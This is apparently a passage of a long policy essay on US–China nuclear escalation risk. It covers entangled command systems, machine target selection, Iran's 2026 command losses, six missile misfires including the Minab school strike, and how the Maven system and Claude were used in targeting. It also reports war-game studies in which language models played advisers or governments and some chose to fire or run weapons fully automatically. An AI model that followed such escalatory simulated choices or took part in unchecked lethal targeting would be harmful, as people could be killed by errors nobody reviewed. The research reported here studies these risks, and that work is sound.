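American early-warning satellites and radars warn of a nuclear attack on the United States, and they also detect conventional missiles in a regional war so that defences can prepare. An enemy firing conventional missiles at American forces therefore has a strong reason to destroy these satellites and radars. Even a few successful strikes could seriously reduce Washington's ability to detect an incoming nuclear attack. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of Russia attacking the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through defences in Europe, and the United States interpreting the attack as preparation for nuclear war.

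Strikes on command posts could lead to nuclear escalation in three ways. In "misinterpreted warning", the country attacked believes that a strike meant for the conventional war is the start of a nuclear one. The "damage-limitation window" arises because American war plans include destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can be launched. If American leaders think they are about to lose the sensors and communications needed for this, they may feel that they must act now or lose the option. Finally, a government may fear that its nuclear weapons will be destroyed unless it uses them, which is what "crisis instability" usually means.

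In a preface added later, Acton denies that the United States could disarm China or Russia this way. He argues that the window is dangerous even if it is imaginary, because political leaders might not know how badly the plan would work. The argument depends on what leaders believe, so it is hard to test or to refute by counting missiles.

Computer attacks add another source of error, since the victim may mistake spying for sabotage. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, as Erickson quotes it, China has placed itself inside the networks of American space and defence organisations, probably both to collect intelligence and to prepare attacks. An American technician who found such an intrusion during a war could not know which purpose it served, and the hackers might not have been told.

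Backup warning systems would help reduce the risk of escalation, because a country with ten ways of receiving a warning has less reason to panic when it loses one. Acton reports, however, that American cost-cutting since the Cold War has reduced the number of backups.

### Those who think the danger overstated

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the chance of a nuclear crisis with China "somewhere between nil and zero" in 2015. He repeated the estimate in a reply to Talmadge, reproduced as Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018). Blair argued that a war would be fought over islands and the sea around them. Both sides would hit the ports, air bases and command centres that supported the fighting, but their intercontinental missiles are far from these targets. In his view, American planners take extraordinary care to avoid nuclear forces,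 and if they struck some by mistake, Chinese leaders would wait to see whether more attacks followed before breaking the no-first-use policy they have held since 1964.

The point about waiting is persuasive, because a government that loses one missile out of hundreds does not need to respond within the hour. Blair is less persuasive on telling missiles apart. Blair correctly says that American forces can distinguish shorter-range dual-use missiles from intercontinental ones, but the difficulty is telling a nuclear DF-26 from a conventional one. Blair also expects attacks on command centres but offers no way of knowing which of them also handle nuclear orders.

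*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (Wu, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side. It examines three routes to nuclear war: leaders who fear losing their weapons, an unauthorised or accidental launch, and an attempt to limit damage by striking first. Wu judges the risk "extremely low", given how well China's forces would survive and how China commands them. But according to the paper's summary, keeping the risk low requires precautions and self-restraint in both countries' war plans.

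*Dangerous Confidence?*, by Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel, finds that Chinese strategists doubt that a war with the United States would go nuclear, which may make them slow to notice when it is about to. American experts worry more about the first use of a nuclear weapon but are more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited. Chinese experts may have become more concerned since that paper. HotAir's *Why China Has Not Acted on Western Warnings* (2025) excerpts an essay saying that, according to Cunningham's recent work, China's nuclear specialists are now well aware of the entanglement problem.

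The two American camps disagree less than their tone suggests. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China* notes that Talmadge and Blair both consider nuclear use unlikely and both expect the danger to grow as China approaches defeat over Taiwan. Blair thinks the most likely trigger is a failing invasion that threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Destroying a command post would also add to that danger by making the invasion fail faster. On the evidence so far, an accidental hit on one nuclear missile would probably not start a nuclear war, but a long campaign of strikes on shared launchers and transmitters might if China were losing.

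### A conventional missile that can reach America

The DF-27 extends this problem to American territory. It is the first conventionally armed intercontinental missile that any country is publicly known to have fielded. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that the missile might also have a nuclear version, and Erickson warns that using missile families with both kinds of warhead raises the risk of misreading in a crisis.

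If China fired three DF-27s at a carrier near Hawaii, American officers would, for much of the flight, see three intercontinental missiles heading roughly towards an American state. They would know that the DF-27 has an anti-ship version, and the carrier's presence would suggest that it was the target, but they could not rule out that the missiles were aimed at Pearl Harbor or carried nuclear warheads.

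Three missiles cannot destroy the American nuclear force because most of its deployed warheads are on submarines, so the president could wait for the impact. Waiting would be harder if the missiles were heading for Alaska, which has an early-warning radar and most of the interceptors that defend the United States against intercontinental missiles. A conventional strike on that radar would be the kind of attack Acton described, and the weapon itself would look nuclear.

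Acton anticipated part of this in 2019. Most American early-warning radars then had little role in conventional war, because no conventional ballistic missile flew far enough for them to detect. Longer-range missiles would give the radars such a role, which would give an enemy a reason to attack them. The DF-27 now gives them that role, and some of the radars are within its range.

### Weapons for a force without a headquarters

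The earlier reasons for autonomy all assumed that someone was still in command. A force that expects its headquarters to be destroyed also wants weapons or units that can keep fighting when no one is left to give orders.

A government can prepare for strikes on its command posts with backup headquarters, pre-delegation to officers, or weapons that carry their own instructions. Pre-delegation is permission given in advance to fire under stated conditions. An order such as "if you lose contact for six hours, attack any carrier in this area" gives much the same permission to a captain as to an autonomous missile. The captain can still hear on a civilian radio that the war has ended, but the missile can use that news only if its designers gave it a way to receive it.

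Both arrangements also deter attacks on headquarters, since an enemy gains less by destroying one if the missiles will be launched anyway. But they increase the risk of mistakes. If 40 units have permission to launch and each has an independent 1% chance per week of using it wrongly, the chance that at least one does so in a given week is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

The PLA has strong reasons to dislike this. The Party insists on central control of the armed forces, and it now has less reason to trust its missile officers. According to Erickson, two Rocket Force commanders lost their posts in investigations, and in 2023 Xi replaced the top leadership with officers from the navy and air force. The replacement commander was later removed too. China also has a large network of dedicated fibre-optic cables on the mainland, so truck-mounted launchers are less likely to lose contact than ships or submarines.

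Entanglement makes pre-delegation even riskier. If a DF-26 brigade had standing permission to fire its conventional missiles, American officers who saw it act without orders from Beijing could not be sure that the permission excluded its nuclear missiles.

In June 2026 Chinese state television reported that the newest missile systems had "streamlined command chains", which could be mistaken for a move towards delegation. According to Global Times' summary of the broadcast, *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026), missile units trained in the Gobi Desert under heavy electronic interference. They can now fire from unprepared sites and need less time to get ready.

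The report does not mention permission to fire without orders. It describes units that switched quickly between modes "in response to changing orders", so they were still under command. A shorter chain of command may mean more central control. If an order passes through four headquarters that each take five minutes, removing two of them saves ten minutes and leaves fewer steps between Beijing and the launch crew, without giving the crew any authority to decide. Against a carrier, cutting the age of a reported position from 30 minutes to 20 shrinks the area of uncertainty by more than half, which is reason enough to want a shorter chain.

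### What happened to Iran's command in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent evidence of what happens when a modern military loses its top commanders. It shows a good deal about who keeps shooting after such losses, but little about nuclear escalation, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the head of the Revolutionary Guard and the chief of the general staff. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026) also reports the deaths of the general staff's head of planning and operations and two senior logistics officers. The United States and Israel had struck more than 2,000 targets by the second day, according to an American official. American forces concentrated on command nodes, air defences and other infrastructure,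 and Israel on leaders and missile launchers, though the division was loose. Both also hit the naval headquarters at Bandar Abbas.

People who could give orders remained. A three-man council took over the supreme leader's duties and had met twice by 1 March. Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the parliament's speaker, both appeared on television. Khamenei had reportedly named Ghalibaf as a deputy to command the armed forces in such a war.

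It is unclear whether those orders reached the units. Iran launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on the first day and about four in the next 24 hours. The Institute for the Study of War suspected that units were struggling to coordinate, because the small waves were poorly timed to overwhelm defences. But the strikes had also destroyed launchers and storage sites, so it is impossible to tell from the number of barrages how much of the drop was due to the loss of commanders.

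The evidence for pre-delegation comes mostly from Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. On 1 March he had to explain why Iranian drones had hit Oman, which had been mediating for Tehran, and he said the attack was "not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance.

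This fits what Iran had said about its plans. Gulf News' *Mosaic defence doctrine* explains that the Guard has spent two decades spreading its commanders, weapons and units across the country so that no single strike can stop them. Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) reports that Araghchi publicly praised the doctrine and said bombing the capital did not affect Iran's ability to fight.

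The claim was also convenient. Arab Times points out that it could serve as an excuse to angry neighbours, and it also signalled to the attackers that killing more leaders would achieve nothing. *Iranian military units cut off from regime leadership* (Zaken, 2026), an article in an Israeli newspaper, reports similar claims from unnamed Gulf diplomats and presents them as signs of the regime's collapse. Araghchi also said the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which suggests some messages were getting through.

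Some Iranian units probably had advance instructions, but the public record does not show that the drones that hit Oman were launched on those instructions. A surviving Guard commander could have ordered the attack without telling the foreign minister. The advance instructions were presumably meant to keep up the rate of fire, and they failed to do so.

Iran's command adapted over the following weeks. By 16 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba was supreme leader and long-serving Guard officers still held the top positions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026* (2026). In early April Iran International (2026) reported an Israeli statement that commanders had moved into mobile command posts after losing their fixed ones, and that Israel had struck one of the mobile posts too.

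Tehran could also still agree to stop, at least for a while. RSIS's *The Iran War* describes a temporary truce brokered by Pakistan, and a preliminary peace deal followed in June. But in July, Hilotin (2026) reported in *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* that Iran's diplomacy and its missile fire were at odds. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, counted six military appointments in 48 hours in August, more than five months after the first strikes.

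The strikes put an opponent of compromise in charge of Iran's missiles. Ahmad Vahidi became acting head of the Guard because the strikes killed his predecessor, and PBS's *6 months in, Iran’s leaders are defying the U.S* reports that he has since been confirmed. By late August Vahidi belonged to a faction that rejected any concessions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026), while President Masoud Pezeshkian wanted to end the war. The strikes may not have caused this split, since the dead commander might have been just as stubborn.

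The successful first strike on Iran settled little, which is a discouraging precedent for a war with China. Iran's attacks became smaller and less coordinated, but they continued, and for months its enemies could not be sure who was directing them. Not knowing who was directing China's forces would be far more dangerous, because China has 600 nuclear warheads.

### What machine target selection would change

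Most of these dangers do not depend on AI. If nuclear and conventional missiles use the same kind of truck, a careful officer with plenty of time can destroy the wrong one, and better image recognition won't help when the two look the same from outside. Chinese leaders also still wouldn't know what Washington intended, and an attack on a transmitter that serves both nuclear and conventional forces would frighten them just as much if a person had chosen the target.

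Software could make such attacks more likely, however, because the most useful command nodes are often those that conventional and nuclear forces share. Suppose China has 20 communications sites, and the four that also serve nuclear forces carry the most traffic. An attacker who picks four sites at random would hit an average of 0.8 shared sites. A program designed to find the four sites whose loss would disrupt the most traffic would select all four shared sites, even without an instruction to attack nuclear forces. Its list may identify the sites only as important, without showing that nuclear forces use them.

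A weapon that searches for its own targets can also attack something its planners never considered. If an officer sends a drone to destroy "any missile launcher in this valley", a nuclear launcher may enter the valley an hour later, and the drone could strike it without anyone having decided to attack a nuclear weapon. A human crew might notice extra guards or unusual vehicles and hold fire, though a crew under attack might not.

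Speed makes this worse. In a slow campaign, a lawyer or a nuclear specialist can review the target list, and leaders on the other side have time to see that the attacks on their nuclear force have stopped at one. If a network finds and strikes 30 launchers in an afternoon, the attack looks to those leaders much more like the sustained campaign that Blair thought would have to come first.

Planners can also program the same software never to attack certain areas and types of target, and it will apply those limits even when a tired officer might forget them. The limits protect only what the planners know about and are willing to leave alone. An American commander under fire from DF-26s would be reluctant to put every DF-26 launcher off limits, and China would gain by hiding its conventional launchers among those that were.

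### The Biden–Xi statement and what it leaves out

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement, a sentence in the accounts of the meeting, did not define control or include a way to check it.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. If an autonomous conventional missile destroyed an early-warning radar, or a drone selected and destroyed a DF-26 launcher, no machine would have made that decision. A person would still decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, but with less information and more reason to fear the worst. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret warnings of an attack.

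The two governments have done little to extend it. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, and said they had agreed to set up military channels to prevent incidents from escalating. Such channels would be useful after a collision at sea, and more useful if they could survive a war in which both sides attack communications. A month later Erickson wrote that China was still unwilling to hold sustained talks on reducing the risks from its missiles. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, about 35 countries endorsed a set of non-binding principles, but China and the United States did not.

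Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* rates nuclear conflict as unlikely and identifies American nuclear deployments in the region as the clearest factor that would raise the risk. It recommends better crisis management and restraint. RAND researchers have looked for ways to adapt American long-range strikes, especially by bombers, so that they remain militarily effective without provoking Chinese nuclear use.

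Acton has suggested a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, where the most important warning and communications satellites orbit, and a rule against computer attacks on command systems. Both would need agreement from China or Russia, and the second would be very hard to verify. A government can also act on its own by building more backups for its warning systems and making one senior official responsible for checking war plans and weapons purchases for the risk of nuclear escalation. For the United States, Acton proposed the under secretary of defense for policy.

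## Six incidents in which missiles hit or threatened the wrong target

The wrong attacks in earlier sections were mostly hypothetical, but real ones have happened for decades. In three of the six incidents below, a missile launched although nobody had ordered an attack. In two, a crew fired on purpose and the missile homed in on a different ship. In the sixth, at Minab in Iran, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which was a school.

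Control can fail at four points: launch authority (who may fire, and when), target data (what planners believe is there), the seeker, and the human review that should catch a mistake in time.

### Three missiles that nobody ordered

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate *Peder Skram* was on manoeuvres in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, when one of its Harpoon anti-ship missiles launched by mistake. The missile, later nicknamed the *hovsa* ("oops") missile, flew about 34 km and exploded among summer cottages on the coast of Zealand. It destroyed four and damaged more than a hundred, but the holiday season had just ended and nobody was hurt. The manufacturer blamed the crew. The navy charged an officer with negligence, and by most accounts a court acquitted him. Politically, the incident led to an argument within Denmark about who was at fault.

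Taiwan's accident was deadlier, and also more dangerous because the missile flew towards mainland China. On 1 July 2016 the patrol ship *Chin Chiang* was in port at Zuoying, preparing for an inspection. An unsupervised petty officer was practising a launch with the console in combat mode instead of training mode, and launched a supersonic Hsiung Feng III. About 75 km out, the missile hit a Taiwanese fishing boat and passed through it without exploding. The impact killed the captain and injured three crew.

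The navy blamed the operator's error and a lack of supervision. It also punished senior officers, and a court later convicted three of the crew. Beijing, which was celebrating the Communist Party's 95th anniversary that day, demanded a responsible explanation. The missile probably lacked the range to reach the mainland, but a Chinese boat could easily have been in the Taiwanese boat's place.

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, from the north of the country. It turned towards Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It flew for about seven minutes, the last 124 km over Pakistan. It carried no warhead and damaged some property but killed no one.

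India's defence ministry made no public statement for two days, then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, which changed the official explanation from malfunction to human error. Pakistan protested, asked why the missile had not destroyed itself in flight, and requested a joint inquiry, which India did not grant.

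All three launches happened during routine peacetime activity, when jamming was no obstacle and an abort command might have worked. But someone has to notice the launch, understand it and send the command, and the Taiwanese missile was in the air for only about two minutes.

### Two missiles that found another ship

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets searched for a British aircraft carrier northeast of the islands. The pilots saw several radar echoes and each fired an Exocet at a large one. The frigate *Ambuscade* detected the attack and fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that produce a false echo. The missiles reportedly flew through the chaff and then locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies, which had no decoys.

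Twelve men died, and the ship sank under tow three days later. Ten helicopters were lost with it, so British troops crossed much of East Falkland on foot. The attack changed little politically, because Britain was already at war and won within three weeks.

The chaff protected the frigate, and the usual British explanation is that it also diverted the missiles to *Atlantic Conveyor*, which had no defence. This is likely, although the missiles left no record of what their seekers detected. *Atlantic Conveyor* was 212 metres long, about the same as *Invincible*, one of the two carriers in the area, so a seeker that selected targets by the size of their radar echo would have been little more likely to select the carrier.

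The Iranian accident happened during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman on 10 May 2020. The frigate *Jamaran* fired an anti-ship missile that hit the support ship *Konarak*, killing 19 sailors and wounding 15. Iran's armed forces said *Konarak* had put a practice target in position and had not moved far enough away from it. If so, the missile's seeker apparently missed the target and homed in on the nearby ship instead. It is unclear from the public account whether *Jamaran* fired too early or *Konarak* was late in leaving.

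The incident was embarrassing within Iran, where people were already questioning how their forces handled missiles. Four months earlier, the Revolutionary Guard had mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A surviving teacher said the second hit less than a minute after the first. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Boys used the ground floor, and 73 of those 120 pupils were boys, though many reports call it a girls' school. The staff had begun sending the children home because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them.

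The building had once belonged to the Guard's naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite pictures showed a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to produce the coordinates. A Tomahawk then flew to those coordinates without needing a seeker to distinguish a school from a barracks.

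Explanations of why nobody corrected the record have piled up since, nearly all from unnamed officials.

| When | What officials or sources told reporters |
|---|---|
| March | The data were outdated, and new technology was an unlikely cause |
| July | Commanders had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again |
| September | A chain of preventable failures included over-reliance on AI |

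The March account comes from The New York Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives much the same account, based on former officers and people familiar with the bombing. The July account comes from CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The September account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's own review, and is relayed in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The Los Angeles Times, cited by The Decoder, also reported that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the military's systems did not deliver it to the people who needed it.

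These accounts are more compatible than they appear in the headlines. The school was on the list because of an old record, and it may have stayed there because people relied on software.

### What Maven did, and what it is blamed for

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described its work in the war at a company conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to do it, including which munitions to use. Maven thus performed most of the functions of a kill web during the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike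 more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), people still selected the targets. How far the software determined their choices is disputed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the Anthropic AI model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude pointed out places of interest to intelligence officers but did not create targets directly. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike.

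Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may well be true without contradicting Bloomberg's report, because software can pass on a wrong label without malfunctioning, and its users can still rely on it too much.

Speed is a poor excuse here. Striking a thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, too fast to study each as it comes up, but buildings do not move and Washington helped choose the day the war began. Unless planners drew up the list at the last moment, they had time to check it. If a proper look at fresh imagery took half an hour per target, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. According to the New York Times, the two responsible intelligence agencies have "dozens, even hundreds" of staff at the military's regional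 and other combatant commands. The Minab record was about ten years out of date, whereas a carrier's position can be too old to rely on after 30 minutes.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by 90%. These teams were the part of the organisation most likely to raise difficult questions. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up the same error.

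*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021. The comparison is a fair warning against treating Minab as a new kind of disaster, but software that lets a military repeat the old mistake faster could still share the blame.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after the strike that commanders should never base a targeting decision solely on an automated recommendation. The principle is sensible, but it might not have prevented the strike on the school, since a person apparently did approve the target. A useful rule would have to specify what information that person must check before approving a target and how recent the information must be.

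The Pentagon has not published its official findings, which could settle some of this. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and that an official later blamed the delay on failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that aides to the defence secretary planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor writes that they were still secret on 26 November.

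President Trump at first blamed Iran. By June American officials had said only that the attack "correlated" with strikes on the neighbouring base. Even full publication may not show how much AI contributed. A military spokesperson, asked about a strike from February 2024, told Airwars that the armed forces cannot tell which strikes relied on machine learning. If that also holds for Minab, investigators may have to reconstruct the software's role from people's memories.

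### Where control failed

| Incident | Deaths | Where control failed | What picked the thing that was hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peder Skram*, 1982 | 0 | Launch authority | Nothing did |
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | 12 | Seeker | Pilots picked an echo, then the seekers apparently picked another ship |
| Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | 1 | Launch authority, then seeker | The seeker alone |
| *Konarak*, 2020 | 19 | Human review (nobody made sure the ship was clear), then probably the seeker | Apparently the seeker |
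| Indian missile, 2022 | 0 | Launch authority | Probably nothing, if it was following a stored route |
| Minab, 2026 | 156 or 157 | Target data, then human review | People, using a list that software may have helped to build |

Automatic target selection contributed to the Taiwanese accident and probably to the losses of *Atlantic Conveyor* and *Konarak*. It played no part in the Danish and Indian accidents or at Minab. Minab is the only one of the six incidents that involved AI, which was used in the planning, and how much it contributed to the mistake is unsettled.

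The Taiwanese case comes closest to what people fear from an autonomous weapon. The missile found and attacked a boat even though no officer had designated a ship or even a stretch of sea. It did so without AI, using an ordinary radar seeker that worked as designed.

The Minab strike killed about five times as many people as the other five incidents combined. The weapon used there followed its targeting instructions more closely than any of the others. Nothing in a missile can correct an order to hit the wrong building, although engineers can fix a seeker that tends to lock onto container ships.

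### Why none of them started a wider war

In Denmark, Taiwan and Iran's exercise, the victims were from the same country that fired the missile, so no foreign government had a reason to retaliate. *Atlantic Conveyor* and the school in Minab were hit during wars already under way, so those strikes could not have started one, though the strike on the school must have made that war harder to end.

In the remaining case, a single Indian missile without a warhead hit a field in Pakistan and killed no one. No others followed, and India was not massing troops. Pakistan could therefore wait for an explanation at little risk, which mattered because India's was slow to come and incomplete.

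Prompt honesty therefore doesn't explain why these incidents stayed small. Washington still hasn't given a full account of Minab after nine months. In the Indian case, it helped that the injured side could safely wait for an explanation, even though the one it got was bad.

Nearly all of this would be missing if a missile accidentally hit an American carrier during a crisis over Taiwan. The victims would be foreigners, possibly hundreds of them. The captain would have to assume that a second salvo was minutes away. Officers in Beijing might not know what had happened, and American forces would be jamming or preparing to attack the headquarters where staff were trying to find out.

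Even a truthful explanation from Beijing that a hit was an accident would also be harder to believe in a crisis. Suppose that in a calm week the chance of a stray Chinese missile hitting a carrier is one in 10,000, and the chance of a deliberate attack is one in a million. A hit would then be 99% likely to be an accident. Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an accident tenfold, to one in 1,000, because more missiles are armed and more crews are tired, but raises the chance of a deliberate attack to one in 100. The same hit would now be 91% likely to be deliberate. These numbers are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend much on their exact values.

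The attack on the American frigate *Stark* is the best evidence against this pessimism. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two Exocets in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq's government called it a mistake and apologised, and Washington accepted that. So a government can lose a good part of a warship's crew and still not retaliate. But the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and nobody in Washington thought Baghdad wanted to fight America as well, so the incident resembles the calm week in the example.

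The Americans could still wait because their nuclear forces were untouched. But a president might not be able to explain the wait to the public while the ship was burning on television.

An incident that stays limited can still have effects years later. The New York Times compares Minab with the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA, working from old maps, mistook the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Three Chinese citizens died. China did not retaliate militarily, but Jiang Zemin reportedly called for a new assassin's mace that month. If the reported date is right, the error in the US target file helped speed up development of the weapons that now threaten American carriers.

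### How little six cases can prove

This list includes only incidents that became public. A missile that is launched by mistake and falls into empty sea may never be reported, and navies have strong reason to keep such launches secret. The list is also skewed towards accidents that did not start a war, because historians would discuss one that did as a cause of the war rather than as a mishap.

Decisions not to fire leave even less evidence. A week after the Indian missile landed, Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. If the report is accurate, the foreign case that looked most peaceful came closer to retaliation than either government admitted. Similar cases may have gone unreported because the officer who decided to wait never told a reporter.

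Only two of the six incidents, the Taiwanese and Indian launches, could plausibly have started a new war between two governments, so only those two test whether an accident can start one. If each had carried a 50% chance of starting a war, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both ended peacefully.

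## What war games and simulations show about machines and escalation

Two real launches are too few to show how easily an accident could start a war, so researchers also study invented crises. In a war game, players act as governments or commanders and decide what to do each turn. Most players have been people, but researchers have recently given the same roles to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, partly because a model can play hundreds of games in the time officials need for one.

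### Machine speed in a Pacific crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game in which human players handled a Pacific crisis with forces that included autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. If two automatic defences could each answer the other's fire within ten seconds, and a first report took five minutes to reach a minister, the machines could trade 30 shots before either government knew about the first one. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that this fear is commonly called "flash wars".

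The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. A government that lets a weapon fire by itself makes it harder for itself to back down, which should make its threats more believable. But the rival cannot see a software setting, so the government would have to announce the change, and the rival might take the announcement as a bluff or as preparation to attack.

RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. For example, a captain may hold fire on seeing an enemy ship turn away, but a missile's seeker detects only the change of course, not the intent behind it.

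This was one exploratory game, and the players presumably had to accept the designers' assumptions about how autonomous forces behave. The game is therefore better evidence of how people would use such weapons than of how the weapons would perform.

The study's most useful idea is to separate who decides from who is at risk. The examples here are only illustrations.

| | People at risk | Only machines at risk |
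|---|---|---|
| People decide | A crewed destroyer whose captain approves each shot | A remotely piloted drone |
| Machines decide | A crewed ship with its defences on automatic | An uncrewed submarine that picks its own targets |

The pace of a fight and the kinds of mistakes made in it depend partly on whether humans or machines make the decisions. Having people at risk affects how much a loss hurts, and so how strongly the public and the president want revenge. The worst combination is probably machines making fast decisions that put people at risk, as when a missile chooses its own target among crewed ships.

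### When nobody is on board

Uncrewed systems may also make restraint easier. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared a strike on Iran, then called it off, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Iran said it had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol plane nearby. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

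Neither case proves that the president held back because the aircraft had no crew, since both presidents had other reasons to avoid a war. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea more directly by running war games with national security professionals and varying whether the lost aircraft had a crew. Teams that lost a drone tended to respond less forcefully.

But an enemy can work this out too. Iran may have been willing to shoot because nobody was aboard. RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with them did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to allies.

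Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 10% chance of starting a fight and the loss of a drone has a 2% chance. If rivals would shoot down one crewed aircraft in a decade but ten drones, using drones raises the expected number of fights from 0.1 to 0.2, because the increase in shootdowns outweighs the lower risk of each one.

The argument applies to only some of the targets in a carrier battle. Either side can destroy a scout drone that finds the fleet, or uncrewed vessels that protect it, without killing anyone. But a carrier has thousands of people aboard, so the argument does not apply to a hit on the carrier itself, whatever weapon is used.

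### Experts with a weapon that misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a simulated crisis between a US carrier strike group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan.

In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

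Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically detectable effect on what the experts recommended. This is uncomfortable because so much depends on a weapon's false-alarm rate, but with only 48 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Teams that began aggressively took aggressive actions again about 94% of the time. Even the teams that began with de-escalation took aggressive actions in the second move about 65% of the time, although it was their own side's weapon that had misfired. ("Aggressive" is the researchers' classification.)

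The researchers also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of experts in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. Compared with the experts, all three models more often chose the order to hold fire unless fired upon, so it is too simple to call them more aggressive than humans.

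Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change what the models did. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A commander who used such a model to hear a range of opinions would mostly have heard the same one.

### Language models as governments

The other early study had no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary nations and had copies of one model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

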